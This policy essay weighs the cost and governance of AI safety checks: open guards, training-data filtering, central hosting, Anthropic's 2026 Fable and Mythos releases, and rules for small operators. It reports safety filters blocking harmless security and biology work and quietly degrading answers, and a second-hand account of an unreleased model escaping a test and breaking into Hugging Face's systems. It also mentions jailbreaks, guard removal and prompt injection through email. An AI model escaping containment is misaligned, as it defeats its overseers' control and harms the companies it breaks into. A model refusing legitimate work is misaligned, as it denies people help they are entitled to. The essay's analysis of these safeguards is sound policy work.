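ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that gives away software for this work. Its Osprey tool applies an operator's rules to events as they happen, and Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Its Coop tool organises human review. The ROOST Model Community brings together developers and users of open guards, including PolicyLM and gpt-oss-safeguard. Ponak and colleagues also introduce a guide from ROOST and Musubi on choosing a guard by its cost, speed, accuracy on the operator's own policy and how easily the operator can change its rules. The guide covers cascades too, including how to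 set the thresholds for passing a case to a larger model.

Before releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI worked with ROOST for months to find out what developers needed and write documentation. Because the model works from a written policy, OpenAI recommends it for new kinds of harm and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. Someone still has to test whether the model applies the policy as its author intended.

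Free tools can still leave control with the supplier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) announces that Coop can now use an OpenAI classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI charges nothing, but organisations must apply and have a way to review flagged images and report them to the American clearinghouse for such cases, both of which Coop provides. The conditions make sense for such material, but OpenAI decides who gets the classifier. ROOST itself draws on investments from major technology companies and philanthropies, according to its *Open Collaboration in Action*. If that support ends, operators can keep software they have already downloaded, but they would need somebody to maintain it.

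### Who can switch the check off?

Even a safety check that takes little compute does not bind users of open-weight models, so it helps only operators who are willing to run it. Anyone who holds a model's weights controls the software around it and can leave the check out. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot prevent either, or recall the copies.

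How much that matters depends on the harm. If willing operators account for a share w of the cases that would cause harm, and their checks stop a share d of those cases, then

share of harm prevented = w × d

For accidents, w may be close to the share of operators willing to run a check. If 95 percent of operators run one that stops 90 percent of accidents, they prevent about 86 percent of all accidents. But someone who wants help with a crime can choose which copy of the model to use, and will choose one without a guard. For deliberate misuse, w is therefore close to zero even if nearly every operator is careful, and raising d from 90 to 99.9 percent prevents almost no additional misuse.

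Outsiders who attack an operator, by contrast, cannot choose its safeguards. Someone who wants a company's customer records has to attack the system that holds them, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the company's AI agent will read. The company is a likely victim, so it has a strong reason to pay for protection. Amazon's separate filter for such attacks would cost $96 a month for the small company's traffic. The processor-based guards from da Cruz Filho and colleagues would not help, because they do not cover such attacks.

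There is little direct evidence on how many operators are willing to run checks. ROOST believes a wide "coalition of the willing" lacks only the tools, and warns that stricter regulation without better tools could mean that "only incumbents can comply". It notes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. A lack of tools would explain this, but so would a preference among providers not to look. Download counts are also a poor guide to willingness. The page for OpenAI's larger safeguard model listed 5,595 downloads in a month, which excludes hosted use and does not show how many people use the model.

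Affordable checks still make sense for everyday harms. Most businesses do not want their chatbots to encourage self-harm or leak personal data, and $60 a month is unlikely to deter them from running checks. Protection against deliberate misuse of open-weight models has to come from something other than the operator's check.

### Safeguards built in before release

Developers can build protection into the weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering removes knowledge instead of adding a refusal that someone can train away, and it requires no extra compute from the operator for each answer.

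Filtering the training data can also take the developer little extra compute. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token takes about 2. A filter with 150 million parameters that read all the training data for a model with 7 billion would add 0.3 billion operations per token to the 42 billion needed for training, or 0.7 percent. The filter is hypothetical, and the estimate leaves out the work of deciding what counts as dangerous.

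The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the missing knowledge, and were the most resistant in all but one of the comparisons. A hobbyist who adapts a model to a new style of writing can also weaken its safeguards by accident. In the study, this kind of innocent training weakened the other safeguards but not filtering. For operators who want to keep a model's safeguards, that may matter as much as resistance to attack. Combining filtering with some of the other safeguards gave stronger protection than filtering alone.

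The protection against further training is limited. Developers typically train a model of this size on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, so 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training data. A determined attacker could train on more, and compute keeps getting cheaper. Filtering also does not help when a request supplies the dangerous information, and it does not change older models that people have already downloaded.

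Filtering training data also suits only some harms. A developer can leave out specialised biology that few users need, but writing a fraudulent email takes the same skills as writing an honest one, and removing those skills would ruin the model. The developer's filtering decision also applies to every copy. A vaccine researcher who needs the missing knowledge cannot restore it by editing a policy, as the user of a run-time guard could. Filtering therefore spreads protection widely but concentrates some control over the rules with whoever trains the model.

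### Can small operators run the model at full strength?

Ord gives a different reason to worry less about open weights. If models improve mainly by using more inference on each task, someone who copies the weights still has to pay for that inference. An open-weight model that needs it is therefore less useful, and less dangerous, than an equally capable one that does not. Ord expects this to reduce the importance of open weights only "somewhat". The gains from extra inference often level off after it has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

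Heavy inference would price out a company serving customers long before it deterred a person with one dangerous question. Suppose GLM 5 needed 100 times as much computation per answer to reach full strength. The small company's monthly bill for 300,000 answers would rise from $630 to $63,000, but a single answer would cost only about 21 cents. Ord makes an exception for cases like this, when someone wants good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons.

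If the guard read only the final answers, it would still cost the company $60, or 0.1 percent of the cost of running the model. Any concentration would come from small operators being unable to afford the compute to run the model, not from the check.

Small models are becoming more capable. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and similar skills. The model size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing needs of campaigns such as automated disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, using past cases to set their scale. Ten V100s, an old type of data-centre card, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate and would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

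These results do not prove that small models can carry out the campaigns well. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that their ability to do every task is not fully established. Developers may also have tuned models to the benchmarks, and 35 percent was well below the best score of 52 percent. But Puri also cites evidence from people, including an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

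Puri measured the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, while Ord's argument concerns the best performance available, the same distinction as in Ord's exchange with Epoch AI. A scam needs only a fixed level, so Puri's trend matters more for many everyday crimes, and the criminals will not install a guard. Ord's argument is stronger for tasks that only the newest agents can do, and only when somebody needs to do many of them. Defenders also benefit as models shrink, since a guard like Shieldstral can now run on hardware that many hobbyists own. But such a guard protects only the people who run it, and anyone can download the better small models.

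## Should rules require safety checks that anyone can afford to run?

The usual argument for making safety checks compulsory is that operators unwilling to run a guard would otherwise go unchecked. People who accept this argument disagree about what the rules should require. Some want checks that are cheap and open enough for anyone to run. Others would let only operators with strong guards offer the most dangerous capabilities, even if that leaves few companies. Other proposals would grade access by risk or use public or shared money to pay for some of the checking.

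### The case for cheap, open checks

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an early and blunt warning that safety rules could concentrate control. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developers of the most capable models, with licensing as one option. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A developer required to give that guarantee could only keep the model in-house and offer the public a narrow, filtered service. The company's own staff would still have the full model, which he says would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them.

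Howard also expected the restriction to fail, because outsiders would try to get the full model by training their own, by taking jobs at a company that has it, or by theft and blackmail. He would instead regulate how people use models. Whoever causes harm would be liable for it. Companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some of those connections would need safety checks beforehand.

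Howard's essay is about controls on developing models, but its argument largely applies to run-time checks too, because a compulsory check that only large companies can run would produce the filtered service he describes.

Howard's own figures weaken the claim that few would have access. He put the cost of training a powerful model at around $100 million and noted that even the smallest company in the Fortune Global 2000 had annual revenue of $7 billion. About 2,000 firms could therefore have afforded to train one. By June 2026, though, Asawa and Gonzalez considered the data, talent and compute needed to match the best models increasingly out of reach, so the concern about access is stronger now than when Howard wrote.

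Advocates of open safety tools have since extended the argument from models to safety checks. ROOST warns that only incumbents may be able to comply with stricter rules. One remedy would be a check that people can download, test and rewrite themselves. If such a check satisfied the rule, hobbyists could keep running their own models and, within limits, setting their own policies. The small guards released in 2026 make such checks practical for many everyday harms.

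### The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

Liability deters people who have something to lose, but it does little to stop someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about such a person in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the same person rarely has both. People who could make a biological weapon tend to have long training, promising careers and stable personalities. A capable model could give the same ability to a disturbed loner by guiding them through each step over weeks or months, much as technical support does.

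Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Other barriers were also weak, judging by an MIT study he cites in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

The argument depends on large numbers of users. If a service has 200 million users and one in 20 million would patiently attempt such an attack (both figures are assumed), the service has ten such users, and only one has to succeed.

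Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not use the help even if it exists, because they might lose patience or fear infecting themselves. He accepts that this could happen but calls it flimsy protection when there could be millions of casualties.

On some models, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of total inference costs. A large company can afford that, but it could save the money by switching the classifiers off, and nothing requires companies to keep them. Amodei fears that competitors will drop them one after another. He would start with transparency requirements and add narrower laws as the evidence of danger becomes clearer. He thinks it may soon be time for such a law on biological weapons.

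Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that if one failure can kill millions, a few well-guarded services are better than a competitive market that includes unguarded ones. Amodei doesn't go that far. He thinks people should probably worry substantially more about large, established actors using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to destroy. He also runs a company that could gain from rules its competitors find hard to meet. Asawa and Gonzalez don't accuse the laboratories of bad faith, but they think it is naive to take the laboratories' advice on regulation at face value.

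### Grading access and sharing the work

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, rejects the choice between open and closed models and proposes that a model's openness depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks. Developers would publish weights only when credible evidence showed that the risks were manageable, and would otherwise restrict access. At present, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and outsiders cannot verify whether either followed its own safety framework.

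If access to a model depends on how it does in a safety assessment, control is concentrated only over the models that fail, and a hobbyist could still download any that pass. But whoever sets the thresholds would have a great deal of power over what others may publish, and a small developer might struggle to pay for a rigorous assessment.

Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions that could do this sort of work without depending on AI companies. Today, the companies decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may study and how much they may publish. The new institutions would do frontier research themselves, train policymakers and give trusted researchers secure access to models' internals. Their imperfect precedent is medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators, advisers and outside scientists all help decide whether the drugs are safe. The essay sketches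 the idea without a budget, and the permanent backers it proposes include the industry that the institutions are supposed to counterbalance.

Neither work directly addresses the cost of run-time checks, but the idea extends easily to them. An institution of this kind could write the policy for an open guard, train the guard, pay red-teamers to attack it and publish the result. This would cover most of the fixed cost that burdens small operators.

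### Anthropic's 2026 releases

Anthropic's handling of access to its models from April to November 2026 was a practical test of these ideas. The company restricted some access, opened some with checks, and later graded the rest.

When Claude Mythos Preview proved much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic decided against a general release and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June the programme was expanding to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, so the programme would reach at most about 0.1% of them. Anthropic could not offer general access because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

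On 9 June Anthropic judged that it had adequate safeguards and released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fires, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Participants in an external reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that confidence in the guardrails was very much the reason for releasing the model then.

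Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the government's controls. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

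Anthropic then narrowed what it blocked. It had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. After experts helped rewrite the classifier's rules, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to a company figure reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, introduced in October. The basic arrangement was still in place in November,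 when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credited the safeguards with making Fable available to everyone and invited organisations to apply for Mythos.

Run-time compute does not seem to have decided who got access. Fable runs more checks than Mythos but costs customers the same per token, although prices are only a rough guide to costs. The visible burden was staffing. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, and later set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. A small developer with an equally capable model would need similar staff even if its classifiers used no compute.

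### Does a run-time condition require central hosting?

If Anthropic published Fable's weights, anyone could run them without the classifiers and would have something close to Mythos. So when a capability is safe to offer only behind a run-time check, its developer has to host the model centrally and keep the weights away from people who might remove the check. This would be true even if the check were free, because users could still easily remove it.

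Central hosting can involve several companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable on their clouds. But Anthropic writes the rules that the classifiers enforce, and it requires all traffic for models of this class to be kept for 30 days, even on other companies' platforms. This is partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. The records give large services another advantage, because an operator with more traffic sees more attacks.

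Whoever controls the classifiers also decides what counts as dangerous. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. The blogger drkpxl writes in *Claude Fable 5* that it did so without telling users until an outcry led Anthropic to make the restriction visible. Anthropic says it blocks attempts to copy Fable because the copies could spread without safeguards. That may well be right, but blocking copies also protects the company from competitors, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives.

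Central hosting also makes it possible to recall a model. In the June suspension, one order removed a commercial model from all its users within hours, which nobody could do to weights that people had already downloaded. People worried about weapons see this as a safeguard, but it also means that a business that depends on the model can lose access because of a single order.

Filtered training data or sealed hardware could make safety less dependent on developers hosting their own models. If filtering kept a model from learning a dangerous capability, its developer could publish the weights. Sealed hardware might let independent hosts run a model that cannot start without its guard, though they would still have to follow the developer's rules.

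Central hosting may also only delay wider access to a capability. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

### When the check refuses the defenders

Defenders outside such programmes have complained most. Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of a company that sells security products, calls the problem a "safety penalty". A security team that asks a hosted model to take apart a piece of malware may get a refusal because the filter cannot distinguish the team from an attacker, while the attacker can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

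Talos gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to investigate with its usual hosted model, but the model refused the forensic request, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the response. This account is second-hand, from a vendor with an interest in the subject, and it doesn't measure how often models refuse. Talos advises teams to start recording their refusal rates.

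Individual researchers reported similar problems, however. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, reported that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. SC Media collected both complaints at the launch. Anthropic had said that it set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

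The classifiers interrupt under 5 percent of sessions on average, which is consistent with the complaints because the interruptions can fall heavily on one profession. If security specialists account for 1 percent of sessions and the classifiers interrupt nine in ten of those, they add only 0.9 percentage points to the average.

Vetted access reduces this burden for those who get it, but it also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender, and applying may be harder for a one-person consultancy than for a bank. Talos favours letting each organisation control its own safeguards. Its suggestions include sending refused requests to a smaller model that the organisation runs itself, and having an industry's members jointly fund and govern a shared model. Talos calls the shared model its most speculative idea, since members would have to agree on a safety policy and might all need the machines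 during the same attack.

If strict central checks lead many teams to switch to their own models, AI will be run in more places, but a smaller share of its use will be checked.

### What current law demands

Western laws mostly require developers to manage risks but let them choose how. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice lists possible safeguards, including monitoring inputs and outputs, filtering training data and granting access in stages. As Özcan and colleagues point out, the Code also describes open-weight models as hard to monitor after release, and it steers their developers towards pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

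The Act has separate duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Systems for these uses will need suitable accuracy and robustness, human oversight and automatic logs. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Logging comes closest to a required computation at the time of use, but logs don't block anything.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law doesn't specify which checks the framework should contain. The law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which is intended for research and innovation more broadly but could in principle support shared safety work.

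An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal framework for sharing models with the government before release, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

| Rule | What it prescribes | Relief for small firms | Relief for open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | managing risk, by any adequate method | no exemption from the main duties | none from the main duties |
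| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (postponed) | results, oversight and logs | simpler documentation, lower maximum fines | none once the use is high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | following one's own published framework | no framework below $500 million in revenue | no separate exemption |
| US executive order of June 2026 | voluntary sharing before release | not needed, as it is voluntary | open-weight models from US companies are exempt |
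| China's rules on generative AI | mainly control of content | the standard covers individuals too | apply to open and closed models |

None of the Western rules would require the hobbyist to buy a second graphics card. But run-time checks can become a condition of release even when no rule requires them. Fable returned to the market after Anthropic had worked with the government on a stronger classifier, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Small developers have even more reason to want such a process, because they are less able than Anthropic to spend weeks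 negotiating.

### Four ways to write a rule

| Rule | Effect on safety | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| The same method for everyone | easy to inspect, but ages quickly | heavy if the method has fixed costs |
| A required outcome | leaves room for better methods, but is hard to prove | depends on who pays for the proof |
| Duties scaled to capability or reach | puts effort where the danger is, if the threshold is right | light for most operators, heavy near the threshold |
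| Publicly funded checks | helps the willing, doesn't bind the unwilling | lowers fixed costs, but may centralize the rules |

A rule requiring a specific method would have become outdated in the past two years. If a regulator had written Anthropic's early 2025 safeguard into law, operators could not have switched to the design that followed a year later, which needed far less compute. When a rule specifies the method, attackers also know exactly what they have to defeat.

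Requiring an outcome avoids this, but somebody has to show that the outcome has been achieved. If a safeguard passes n independent tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below p once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

Showing that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds would take about 300,000 tests, equal to almost a third of a year's traffic for the small operator in the earlier cost model. A rule could spare operators this expense by letting them rely on tests that a developer had already run on a particular model and guard together, as long as they changed neither.

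The regulator must also define what counts as failing a check. After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The comparison with existing tools should favour small operators, since an older open model adds little to what everybody already has. But the companies drafting the scale are among the largest in the industry, so they would still set many of the rules even if the standard were sensible.

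If duties are scaled, the measure should depend on the harm. Turnover and visitor numbers, which the EU's copyright exemption uses, suit harms that grow with the audience, such as harassment or bad medical advice. A single user can do serious harm with a weapon, so duties meant to prevent that should depend on what the model can do. SB 53 mixes the two approaches by exempting smaller companies from publishing a framework even if their model passes the compute threshold. Few companies with modest revenue can train such a model, but a well-funded start-up might. Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, because better methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less compute.

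Public funding looks cheaper than having each small operator pay for its own checks. If 1,000 small operators each spent the $200,000 a year assumed earlier, they would spend $200 million a year in total. Five competing open guards at $2 million each would cost $10 million. All these figures are assumptions. Funding several guards would also prevent one jailbreak from working everywhere and one agency from defining harm for everybody.

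For everyday harms, the most promising combination is a required outcome, lighter duties for small services, and a free guard that is good enough to meet the requirement. The hobbyist could then comply using only the first graphics card. For help with biological weapons, it is hard to avoid duties based on a model's capability, and these will restrict some models to a few hosts as long as users can remove the checks. For these models, public money is better spent on independent testing and on deciding fairly who gets access.

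### Where the sides disagree

A simple inequality shows what the dispute is about. Restricting a capability is worthwhile if

Δm × M > Δc × C + L

where Δm is how much the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophic misuse and M is the damage such misuse would do. Δc is how much it raises the chance that somebody abuses concentrated power, C is the damage from that, and L is the value of the legitimate work it prevents.

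Howard and Amodei both think M and C could be enormous. They disagree mainly about the changes in probability, Δm and Δc. Howard expects people to get around restrictions, which makes Δm small, and expects restrictions to create a dangerous elite, which makes Δc large. Amodei expects good classifiers to stop most of the unskilled attackers he fears, and hopes narrow laws will keep the side effects small.

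There is little evidence about either probability. Anthropic estimates that models double or triple the likelihood of success, which matters much more if many people try and already have some chance than if almost nobody tries. Nobody has observed enough attempts to know which is the case. Abuse of concentrated AI power is at least as hard to forecast. The 2026 episodes were only milder forms of it, such as a model disappearing overnight and a company deciding which professions to serve.

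More is known about whether cheap checks are good enough, because researchers can test them. Anthropic's probe-based check was effective against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it cost very little to run. Fable's classifiers were also effective against misuse in cybersecurity, but they blocked a great deal of legitimate work. Better classifiers would reduce L for everyone. After the August update, for example, Fable could answer many ordinary medical questions that it had previously passed to a weaker model. But better classifiers would not persuade Howard that a few companies should hold the full model, or Amodei that it is safe to publish the weights.
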